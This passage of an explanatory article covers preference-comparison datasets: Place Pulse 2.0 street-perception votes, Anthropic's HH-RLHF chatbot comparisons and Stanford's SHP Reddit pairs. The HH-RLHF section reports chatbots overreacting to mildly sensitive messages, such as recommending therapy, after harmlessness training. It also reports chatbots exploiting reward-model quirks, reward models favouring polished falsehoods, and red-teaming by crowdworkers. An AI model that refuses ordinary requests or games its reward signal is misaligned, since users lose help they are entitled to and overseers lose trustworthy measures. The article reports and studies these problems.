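| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Once a pair is in the right order, the printed hinge loss has no further effect on its scores, while the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gap by smaller and smaller amounts. Surprising votes also have a stronger effect under the hinge loss. When the chosen image's deficit grows from 1 to 3, the hinge loss's slope triples, while the Bradley-Terry loss's slope rises by only about 30%. A mistaken click on an easy pair can therefore distort the scores more under the hinge loss. The hinge loss also uses no probabilities, so a difference in f can't be converted directly into how often people would choose one image over the other.

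Another problem with the printed formula is that a network can reach a ranking loss of zero by giving every image the same score. Moving all the scores closer together also reduces the loss, without correcting any pair. A margin would prevent this, because equal scores would then give a loss of 1 per comparison. The results show that the scores did not collapse to a single value. Dubey and colleagues describe their loss as identical to that of the ranking support vector machine, which normally has a margin, so their code may have included one that the formula omits. Training can also work without a margin, because the scores start out random and the network may learn a useful order while correcting the pairs it has wrong.

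### Results for safety

The researchers trained on 65% of the safety comparisons, validated on 5% and tested on 30%. These are the results of the main methods, with VGGNet as the encoder in every row except the first.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-made image features, then a ranking support vector machine | 56.7% |
| Pair classifier | 65.3% |
| Pair classifier, then TrueSkill scores from its predictions | 67.8% |
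| Features from the pair classifier, then a ranking support vector machine | 72.4% |
| Ranking network | 73.5% |

The hand-made features summarised texture, colour and layout, like those in Streetscore. They had worked well for two American cities but did little better than guessing across 56 cities.

A ranking support vector machine, like the ranking network, gives every image a score. The score is a weighted sum of the image's features, with weights learned so that chosen images tend to score higher than rejected ones. Adding the support vector machine to the classifier's features raised accuracy by 7.1 points, and training the ranking branch together with the encoders added only another 1.1. With AlexNet, the support vector machine did slightly better than the ranking network, at 65.5% against 64.1%. Most of the improvement over the pair classifier therefore seems to come from learning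 a score for each image, rather than from learning the score and the encoders together. However, the ranking network kept improving as the researchers added data, while the pair classifier levelled off after about 60% of the training comparisons.

The 73.5% accuracy is above the 50% that guessing would give, but 100% is out of reach because people disagree. Zhang and colleagues split the votes on repeated pairs in half and found that the halves agreed on 78% to 87% of pairs, depending on the question. The repeated pairs are a tiny part of the data and may not be typical.

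The test was also easier than scoring a new city. The researchers split the comparisons at random, not the images, so most test images had probably already appeared in training, in other pairs. They also mapped the network's scores for 22,282 images from six cities outside the dataset, including Seoul, Durban and Buenos Aires. They had no votes for these cities, so they could report only that the scores looked sensible.

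### More cities or more comparisons?

Place Pulse 2.0 had more varied images and more comparisons than its predecessor. To separate the effects of variety and quantity, Dubey and colleagues trained one version of the ranking network on 73,806 safety comparisons from Place Pulse 1.0 and another on the same number from Place Pulse 2.0, then tested both on Place Pulse 2.0. Training on Place Pulse 2.0 instead of 1.0 raised accuracy from 60.9% to 66.2% with PlacesNet and from 59.8% to 61.9% with AlexNet, but only from 64.1% to 64.2% with VGGNet.

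With the full training set of 240,587 comparisons, VGGNet reached 73.5%, PlacesNet 68.8% and AlexNet 64.1%. Almost all of VGGNet's gain came from the extra comparisons. The researchers suggest that it gained little from variety alone because it is the deepest of the three networks and needs the most data. The test slightly favoured Place Pulse 2.0, because its training and test comparisons came from the same cities and survey.

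Place Pulse 2.0 also helped predict comparisons between the older Place Pulse 1.0 images. The researchers used features from a classifier trained on Place Pulse 2.0 to fit a ranking support vector machine to comparisons from Place Pulse 1.0. It predicted held-out comparisons with 81.6% accuracy. The best earlier result was 70.2%, from a model trained on Place Pulse 1.0 alone.

### Can one question stand in for another?

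Dubey and colleagues also trained a ranking network for each question and tested each network on all six questions. Each row below is a network, each column is a test question, and the figures are pairwise accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on (comparisons collected) | Safe | Lively | Beautiful | Wealthy | Boring | Depressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (370,134) | 73.5 | 67.7 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 42.3 |
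| Lively (268,494) | 63.8 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 53.7 |
| Beautiful (166,823) | 61.2 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Wealthy (137,688) | 60.7 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 65.7 | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| Boring (111,184) | 48.6 | 55.6 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 66.1 | 59.8 |
| Depressing (114,755) | 54.5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 57.2 | 62.8 |

Every network did best on its own question. But the safety network was only 2.6 points worse at predicting liveliness than the liveliness network, and 3.9 points worse at predicting beauty than the beauty network. Networks were generally more accurate on their own question when it had more comparisons. People may also agree less about what looks depressing than about what looks safe, and the table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

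The results for boring and depressing are puzzling. An accuracy below 50% means that a network usually gives the higher score to the street people did not choose, which makes sense when the safety network predicts which street looks more depressing. But the network trained on depressing streets tended to pick the safer one, and the network trained on lively streets picked the more boring one 58.9% of the time. The paper does not discuss these reversals, which are a reason not to rely on the smaller figures in the table.

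### Comparisons made by the network

A trained network can compare any number of image pairs. Dubey and colleagues used theirs to generate 30 synthetic comparisons per image, each against a random opponent, then gave the results to TrueSkill as if they were human votes. This produced stable scores for every image, including those with very few human votes, and they used the same method to map the six new cities.

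Synthetic votes average out some of the pair classifier's inconsistencies, which probably explains the rise from 65.3% to 67.8%. The ranking network already gives each image a score. If that score decides the winners, an image's share of wins against random opponents only estimates its rank, so the procedure changes the scale without adding information about what people think. The synthetic votes also repeat the network's mistakes. It rated wooded highways as very safe and tended to rate overcast scenes as boring. Another 30 comparisons would only make such scores look more certain.

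Using synthetic comparisons, the researchers found that safety scores shared 80% of their variation with liveliness scores, 83% with beauty scores and 65% with wealth scores. The wealth figure is close to the 69% that Salesses and colleagues found between safety and class using human votes. But the newer figures describe the networks' predictions, and networks that start from the same encoder may rely on the same visual cues even where people distinguish between the questions.

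### Ties and missing information about voters

People called the two images equal in 13.2% of comparisons, and Dubey and colleagues left these out. This discards information, because a tie suggests that two images should have similar scores. It also makes the test easier by removing pairs that people found hard to separate. If the researchers had kept the ties and counted each as half right, the 73.5% accuracy for safety would have fallen to about 70%, assuming that safety had the same share of ties as the other questions. They left predicting ties for future work.

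The researchers did not ask voters for their age, gender or background because Place Pulse 1.0 had found no differences between such groups, but that survey covered only four cities in two countries. Web analytics show that voters came from 162 countries, with 31.4% from the United States and 22.4% from India. The researchers recruited many of them through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers with interests such as architecture or online games. The votes can't be used to check whether residents of Seoul or Durban would score their own streets the same way as other voters. The later SPECS survey was better suited to studying that question.

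### Current models and maps

Many newer models have gone back to scoring images first. Moreno-Vera and Poco (2025), in *Assessing Urban Environments with Vision-Language Models*, calculated a Q-score for every image and trained a model to label each image safe or unsafe. Their system generates a description of each photograph and combines it with the image. Its accuracy was 82.55%, compared with 48% to 76% for the earlier models they list.

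These figures are not comparable with 73.5%, the share of pairs put in the right order. As with Streetscore, accuracy in sorting images into two classes depends on how many images lie near the dividing line. The labels are also noisy because they come from scores based on a few votes each. Moreno-Vera and Poco also found that about 2,471 locations have more than one image ID, so the votes for what should be one image can be split between several IDs.

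Vision-language models, which answer in text about images, can also judge streets without any training on the dataset. Beneduce and colleagues tested four of them, including GPT-5.1, on the 1,530 images with at least 22 safety votes. They labelled the half with the higher TrueSkill scores safe and the rest unsafe. The models scored 65% to 69% on F1, which combines the share of "safe" answers that were correct with the share of safe images found. Answering "safe" every time would score about 66% if all the images were pooled. The models called only 5% to 25% of images unsafe, although about half were labelled unsafe. They did better at ranking cities. The share of a city's images that they called unsafe had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the share labelled unsafe.

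People who want scores for their own photographs can download ready-made models. The Global Streetscapes project, which collected 10 million street images, released *human perception place pulse*, with one model for each question. Reported accuracy ranges from 61.6% for boring to 77.1% for lively. The scores run from 0 to 10 and come from classifiers trained without a ranking loss. A safety score of 8 means that the classifier gives the image an 80% probability of being in the safe class, so the score measures the classifier's confidence rather than how safe the street looks compared with others. ZenSVI, a Python package, offers similar classifiers that can score a whole folder of images with a few lines of code.

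Researchers often use such scores to study what correlates with a street's appearance. Han, Lieu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Streetscapes Still Matter for Customer Ratings of Eating and Drinking Establishments*, scored the streets around 744 restaurants, bars and cafes in Washington, DC. Places on safer-looking streets had higher Yelp ratings, and the relationship was weaker where people depended more on cars. The analysis controlled for opening hours and visitors' income, among other things, but it cannot show that improving a street would improve a restaurant's rating, because good restaurants may also choose attractive streets.

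In 2026 Mendoza, Satera and Vergara used local votes to check the global ones. They built one set of safety models from Place Pulse and another from the judgements of people in Quezon City in the Philippines, then compared both with the locations of traffic crashes. This is a more useful check than inspecting a map by eye, though crashes are only one of the dangers people might think of when judging which place looks safer.

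*You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) uses the six Place Pulse qualities without the human votes. To measure how streets change, it has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate photographs from 0 to 10 on those qualities and on six physical conditions, such as greenery and the state of the pavement. Because a company can alter a model without changing its name, the study compares only scores produced in the same batch.

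Some maps of perceived safety are based on data other than Place Pulse. In *Cross-View Urban Sensing*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila to study which groups live near less appealing streets. Street photographs covered only 13% to 31% of the road networks, so they predicted scores for the rest from satellite data and other information about each area. Their labels came from a model trained on 22,637 ratings of Amsterdam by 331 people. The satellite-based predictions matched that model's scores well, but this doesn't show that residents of the four cities would agree with either.

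## HH-RLHF: reward models from choices between chatbot replies

HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Its name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected the comparisons, trained scoring functions on them and used the scores to train chatbots.

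### Choosing between two replies in a live conversation

Crowdworkers in the United States, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, typed messages to a chatbot. At each turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, each with everything said so far as its context.

For the helpfulness data, workers asked the chatbot for help with any text-only task, such as answering a question or editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers reversed the red-team labels for training so that the reward model would give the less harmful reply the higher score.

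This design made the red-team conversations steadily worse, because each one continued from the more harmful reply. The data contain many examples of what a chatbot should not say, but few skilful answers to someone with bad intentions. Bai and colleagues recommend that others have workers choose the better reply instead.

Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Like the Place Pulse 2.0 researchers, Bai and colleagues left out ties. They dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

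The comparisons came in three batches, or tranches, as the chatbots improved.

| Tranche | Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, showing the best of several replies (usually 16) according to an early scoring function | 52,000 | 2,000 |
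| Online | Chatbots trained with RLHF and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The public release includes helpfulness comparisons from all three tranches and harmlessness comparisons only from the base tranche. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, count 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, together slightly more than the 162,000 comparisons in the table.

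### From language model to preference model

Bai and colleagues call their scoring functions preference models, although most researchers now say reward models. They built seven, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in three stages:

1. A language model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing.
2. The researchers add a scoring layer, and the model learns from comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.
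3. The model learns from the crowdworkers' comparisons.

The model outputs its score at a special marker placed after the reply. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and, as is common, goes through the comparisons once.

The second stage exists because human comparisons are expensive. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), introduced it and found that it worked better when each original ranking was replaced with two new pairs. If text A had beaten text B, the model learned to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and B higher with the label "bad" than with the label "good". After further training on 500 comparisons from a new task, models prepared this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models prepared on the original rankings. The likely reason is that a model trained to rank Reddit comments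 has to unlearn that ranking before it can learn a different one.

The same paper tested whether a model learns better from comparisons than from imitating good examples. Comparisons worked much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. For answers that are either right or wrong, such as code that must pass a test, the two methods were about equally good at picking out the better answer.

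### Converting scores to Elo points

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare whole chatbots, and reported the results as Elo ratings. To check the preference model's predictions against these ratings, they needed to convert one scale to the other. The two formulas for the chance of winning are

- from Elo ratings: 1 / (1 + 10^(−ΔE/400)), where ΔE is the difference in Elo points
- from preference-model scores: 1 / (1 + e^(−Δr)), where Δr is the difference in scores.

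They give the same chance when 10^(ΔE/400) = e^(Δr). Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives ΔE × ln 10 / 400 = Δr, so

ΔE = (400 / ln 10) × Δr ≈ 174 × Δr.

One score point is therefore worth about 174 Elo points.

### Accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy rose slowly with more data and larger models. For models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

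accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the formula gives 66% for the smallest model and 72% for the largest with 80,000 comparisons. Doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. Gaining five points from data alone would take 28 times as many comparisons.

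Accuracy also fell as the replies got better. The final preference model reached 74% on test comparisons from the base tranche, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on the online ones. Two good replies tend to be close in quality, and telling them apart may take more skill. The training data also contained fewer good replies.

A model can be right only 70% of the time and still be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are accurate, because many pairs really are close. With a well-calibrated model, people choose the higher-scored reply in 73% of the pairs whose scores differ by 1, and in 88% of those whose scores differ by 2. The preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scored reply somewhat more often than the scores implied. These checks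 used replies similar to the training data, and calibration got worse at high scores.

### Disagreement and confident falsehoods

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the test comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If both groups recognised the better reply equally often and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 75% of the time, since 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. Even a perfect scoring function would then match only about 75% of the crowdworkers' choices. The true limit could be higher, because a model can also learn habits that the crowdworkers share. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the preference models were several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

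Bai and colleagues spot-checked the writing of their most prolific workers rather than selecting workers for agreement. They expected people who wrote interesting conversations to be good judges of replies. When they tried having workers review each other's choices, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement could therefore have removed some of the most useful conversations.

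The crowdworkers also did little fact-checking. Their instructions warned them that the chatbot often invented facts and web addresses, yet they often preferred replies with broken links. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 of the dataset's preferred answers to factual questions and found more than 40% of them incorrect. The rejected answers may have been wrong too, so the workers did not necessarily choose wrongly that often. But training on these choices does little to make a model score true answers above plausible but false ones.

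On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference models chose the better reply in 86% of pairs, compared with an average of 75% for people. But in three pairs they strongly favoured the worse reply, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, someone asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the chatbot says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply gives a detailed explanation, supposedly from a government website, in which there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 votes. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) Anthropic's researchers wrote both replies, while the models had trained only on machine-written ones, which may partly explain the error.

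### When the score becomes a training target

Bai and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train chatbots with RLHF. This training pushes a chatbot towards any reply that scores well, including replies that do so only because of the preference model's mistakes. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising but the replies stop improving or get worse.

An early version of the chatbot had this problem with harmlessness. A chatbot can get a high harmlessness score just by refusing, which is easy to learn. Many of the trained chatbots overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed even slight unhappiness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

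To study overoptimisation without collecting more human choices, the researchers split the comparisons into two halves and trained a separate preference model on each. They trained a chatbot to score highly on the first model and used the second only to check its progress. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting quirks of the first model. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. Both halves of the data came from the same workers, so the two models may share errors that this test would miss, such as scoring confident falsehoods too highly.

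The researchers also measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the trained model and π₀ the original, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of ln(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) over replies written by π.

For example, suppose training made the model write only the best tenth of its original replies, in the same proportions as before. Each of those replies would be ten times as likely, so the KL divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model from drifting too far. Bai and colleagues multiplied the divergence by just 0.001. Since it usually stayed below 100, the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a score point.

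During much of the training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues offer an explanation. If training changes the model by a small amount δ, the reward rises in proportion to δ. The KL divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so it grows in proportion to δ². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

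When crowdworkers compared versions of the chatbot from different points in training, its Elo rating rose much less than the preference model had predicted. Much of this discrepancy arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts used for the prediction. The conversion to Elo also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that score differences between successive versions add up, but people's choices may imply a smaller total difference.

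One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the improved chatbot's replies, as Christiano and colleagues did with Atari games. Bai and colleagues tested this by training two chatbots on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. One used only the base tranche, and the other used an even mixture of all three tranches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture.

### Later research on overoptimisation

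In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used its choices to train "proxy" reward models, optimised outputs against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write that the gold score in these experiments first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, according to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), while the size of the model being optimised made little difference across the two sizes tested.

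Aouad and colleagues asked how much the number of comparisons limits the improvement. In their simplified model, the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation v, and

gain ≤ v × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The limit follows from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most v × √(2 ln N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so training can do no better than find the best of those. K sets a similar limit, because choosing the best of N replies produces a divergence of roughly ln N.

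Under this formula, the gain grows very slowly with more data. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 22%. The allowed divergence should also grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a larger divergence risks overoptimisation and a smaller one wastes information.

The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters instead of human judges. For their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But ln M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels contained noise. The experiment therefore strongly supports slow growth but provides little evidence about its exact form.

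A reward model can also be more accurate on a fixed test and still be worse to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that act as judges by reading two stories and naming the better one, instead of giving each a score. Some judges answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But story-writing models trained with the immediate judges wrote better in seven of eight matched tests, according to the gold model. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by the end, while the writer trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961.

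The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate scoring function. DPO scores a reply as β × ln(π(reply) / π_ref(reply)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy and β is a constant, and then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores. In this study, a judge supplied the preferences by comparing two new replies at each step.

The result needs some caution because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold model answered immediately and had learned in the same way as the other judges of that kind, which could have favoured them. A smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues still give a good reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone. Training keeps producing new replies, and the results of training depend on which pairs the judge gets wrong as well as how many.

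A common way to reduce overoptimisation is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. Like the split-data experiment, this method reveals only mistakes that the models don't share.

### How many of the labels are wrong?

Researchers still train on HH-RLHF, but they also use it as an example of unreliable labels. Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely, largely because researchers count different things as wrong.

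Song and colleagues looked for labels that contradict those of similar conversations. For each comparison, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts, showed each one to a language model as an example, and measured how much it changed the probability that the model gave to the original label. This flagged 8,500 unusual comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each of these with the similar comparison that contradicted it most, and identified 3,873 flawed records, 2.4% of the training data. In some of them, workers had apparently preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

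The true number of flawed records could be much higher, because Gemini also flagged 14.9% of randomly chosen comparisons. But it may just have a strict standard for errors. When the researchers repeated the process on the test data, Gemini flagged 191 errors, and only 38 of them were also errors according to both Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick. No humans rechecked the labels.

Correcting or deleting the flawed training records raised a new model's accuracy on the original test set only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%. The model had 9 billion parameters and was trained with DPO, but it was no more accurate than Anthropic's 2022 models, which were four years older. The comparison is rough because the test sets and training methods differ, but it suggests that disagreement in the labels limits accuracy more than the models' abilities do.

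*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a far higher estimate, with noisy labels making up 39% of HH-RLHF and under 4% of HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. The 39% probably includes many close calls, and perhaps systematic mistakes that models can learn to predict. It cannot all come from workers clicking the wrong reply at random, because even a perfect model would then match only 61% of the test labels, and real models do better.

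*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the HH-RLHF labels, then reversed the 25% that conflicted with the model's scores. A chatbot trained on the new labels beat a baseline chatbot in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. The reversals evidently helped overall, but many could still be wrong. They may have helped mainly by making the labels more consistent.

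Similar replies are another likely source of disagreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar replies than UltraFeedback, a newer dataset. When the researchers reversed some labels at random, predictions on HH-RLHF moved faster towards 50% than on most of the other datasets, which suggests that its labels were noisier to begin with. But a split vote on two nearly identical replies correctly shows that neither is clearly better, provided that the dataset keeps both votes.

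The replies in HH-RLHF are also dated. *PLC-DPO* (2026) includes experiments on both HH-RLHF and HH-Golden, a version that replaces the preferred replies with newer, higher-quality ones.

### Newer datasets and benchmarks

Newer preference datasets are often much larger, and AI models supply many of their labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million after checks by people and by language models following human guidance. Its reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher on average across seven benchmarks than the best earlier model with 70 billion. This suggests that careful data selection can make up for a much smaller model, at least on those tests.

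Some developers also keep information that Anthropic discarded. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a model whose training gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality between the replies, as estimated by GPT-4o. Another model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 separate qualities instead of one score. The developers of an earlier Skywork dataset had to remove 4,957 comparisons because they overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, a popular benchmark, and could have inflated the model's results.

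The HH-RLHF test set measures whether a model predicts a worker's choice, while many newer benchmarks measure whether it recognises a correct answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives reward models four replies to each of 1,865 prompts. Usually only one reply is acceptable, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

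A sixth category, called Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure that spread. If a reward model strongly favoured "red" over other correct answers, training would push a chatbot to say "red" every time.

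Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also found that training on the data more than once can help, although the usual practice, which Anthropic followed, is a single pass.

Predicting what people prefer in ordinary conversation is still difficult. *DualEval* (2026) reports results for two reward models on pairs of replies where people had chosen a clear winner. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary model predicted the winner 74.2% of the time and a public one 59.6%. On 120 mathematics prompts, where answers are usually right or wrong, the two models scored 87.5% and 70.8%.

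Reward model benchmarks now cover long research reports, as in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), but a high score still doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a chatbot well. Malik and colleagues found that training results could be much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different families of language model, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

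## SHP: comparisons inferred from Reddit votes

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments, each labelled with the comment that users supposedly preferred. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford inferred these preferences from votes that Reddit users had already cast, which gave them a large dataset of human-written replies without paying anyone to judge them. However, the users voted on comments individually, whereas the workers for HH-RLHF chose between two replies.

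### Turning votes into preferences

Reddit consists of forums where users post questions and others comment. Anyone can vote a comment up or down, and its vote total is 1 plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. SHP covers 18 forums on subjects such as physics, law and pet health. More than half the pairs come from four forums, on engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's opinions.

The simplest method is to label the comment with the higher total as better, as Anthropic did with Reddit data in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. But early comments tend to collect more votes just because more people see them. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher total, since being posted earlier can't explain its lead.

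Suppose a post has three comments. One appears at 9:00 and reaches a vote total of 12, another appears at 10:00 and reaches 40, and the third appears at 14:00 and reaches 25.

| Pair | Vote totals | Result | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 and 10:00 | 12 and 40 | Kept, with the 10:00 comment preferred | 3.3 |
| 9:00 and 14:00 | 12 and 25 | Kept, with the 14:00 comment preferred | 2.1 |
| 10:00 and 14:00 | 40 and 25 | Left out, because the earlier comment leads | – |

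The score ratio, which SHP records for every pair, is the higher total divided by the lower one.

One line in Stanford's description of the dataset states the timing rule backwards, requiring the preferred comment to be "no later than" the other. In the example, that would keep only the pair in the last row. The line must be a slip, because the same description explains why the preferred comment has to be the later one. Each record also lists the number of seconds from the rejected comment to the preferred one, and this number is never negative. Some users of the data overlook the rule. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which tests a method for steering language models on 1,000 SHP examples, describes the preferred comment only as the higher-rated one.

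The researchers also required every comment to have a net score of at least 2, so even the rejected comments had more upvotes than downvotes. SHP therefore contains few very bad answers, which a reward model should learn to recognise.

### What the timing rule does to the data

Under this rule, the data contain no pairs in which an earlier comment is preferred to a later one. The earliest comment on a post can therefore appear only as the rejected one, and the latest only as the preferred one. If the earliest comment is also the most popular, all its pairs are excluded.

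This gives a model a possible shortcut, because posting times alone would predict every label. A model given only the text doesn't have those times, but it may be able to recognise late comments by their wording. They might, for example, refer to what others have said or correct an earlier mistake. A model could learn to favour such phrases whether or not they make an answer more helpful. To find out how much this matters, researchers could train a model to tell early comments from late ones, using comments sampled without regard to votes, and test how well it predicts SHP's labels.

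The pairs are also not fully independent, because the same comment can appear in several of them. The 9:00 comment is in both of the surviving pairs above, and a post with 50 comments, the most that the researchers collected, could produce 1,225 pairs. A model can memorise that a particular comment usually loses without learning why. To keep this from inflating the test results, the researchers put all the pairs from a post in the same set (training, validation or test). This is stricter than the random split of comparisons in Place Pulse 2.0.

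SHP's preferences within a post are always transitive because they all come from one list of vote totals, so their transitivity is not evidence that people's preferences are consistent. Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry score to each comment would not work, because the comment with the highest total in a post never loses.

### How well models predict the labels

The Stanford team trained a version of Google's FLAN-T5 language model with 3 billion parameters on all 18 forums. Its pairwise accuracy was 72% to 73% overall and ranged from 65% to 80% on individual forums. These figures exclude pairs longer than the model's limit of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Models did poorly on forums unrelated to their training data, such as when a model trained on cooking questions was tested on answers about cars. The team recommends making few passes through the data, because the same comments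 appear in multiple pairs. When the text is too long, it recommends shortening the post rather than the comments.

The team also released two models trained on both SHP and the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. SteamSHP-XL, with 3 billion parameters, is 72.8% accurate, and SteamSHP-Large, with 780 million, is 72.0% accurate. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reached a higher accuracy on SHP, 80% to 83%, by training all the parameters of Google's PaLM 2 models.

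Using less data sometimes helped. On the cooking forum, the Stanford team trained a model only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, with no more than five pairs per post. It became more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, including those below 2, which it had not seen in training, and did about as well on the rest. This suggests that many labels on close pairs are noise, but the limit on pairs per post may also explain some of the improvement.

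The score ratio is only a rough guide to strength of preference because it doesn't account for how many people voted. Scores of 4 and 2 have the same ratio as scores of 400 and 200. Each comment starts at 1, so without downvotes, scores of 4 and 2 mean three upvotes for one comment and one for the other. If four upvotes were divided at random between two equally good comments, the split would be at least that uneven 62.5% of the time, whereas a split of 399 to 199 would almost never happen by chance.

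### Measuring difficulty in bits

Accuracy does not take account of how confident a model is. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed a measure that does, and the Stanford team asks people who use SHP to cite that paper. Its starting point is that encrypting a text leaves the information in it intact but makes it useless to a model that can't decrypt it. How difficult a dataset is therefore depends on V, the family of models trying to learn from it. The usable information is

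I = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here Y is the label and X is the text. Each H is the lowest average of −log₂ p that a model in the family can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. The model gets the text as input for H(Y | X) but not for H(Y).

SHP lists the two comments in random order, so a model without access to them can't exceed 50% accuracy, and H(Y) is 1 bit. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the average of −log₂ p is the usual loss divided by ln 2 (about 0.693). The usable information in bits is therefore 1 − L/ln 2, where L is the lowest achievable loss.

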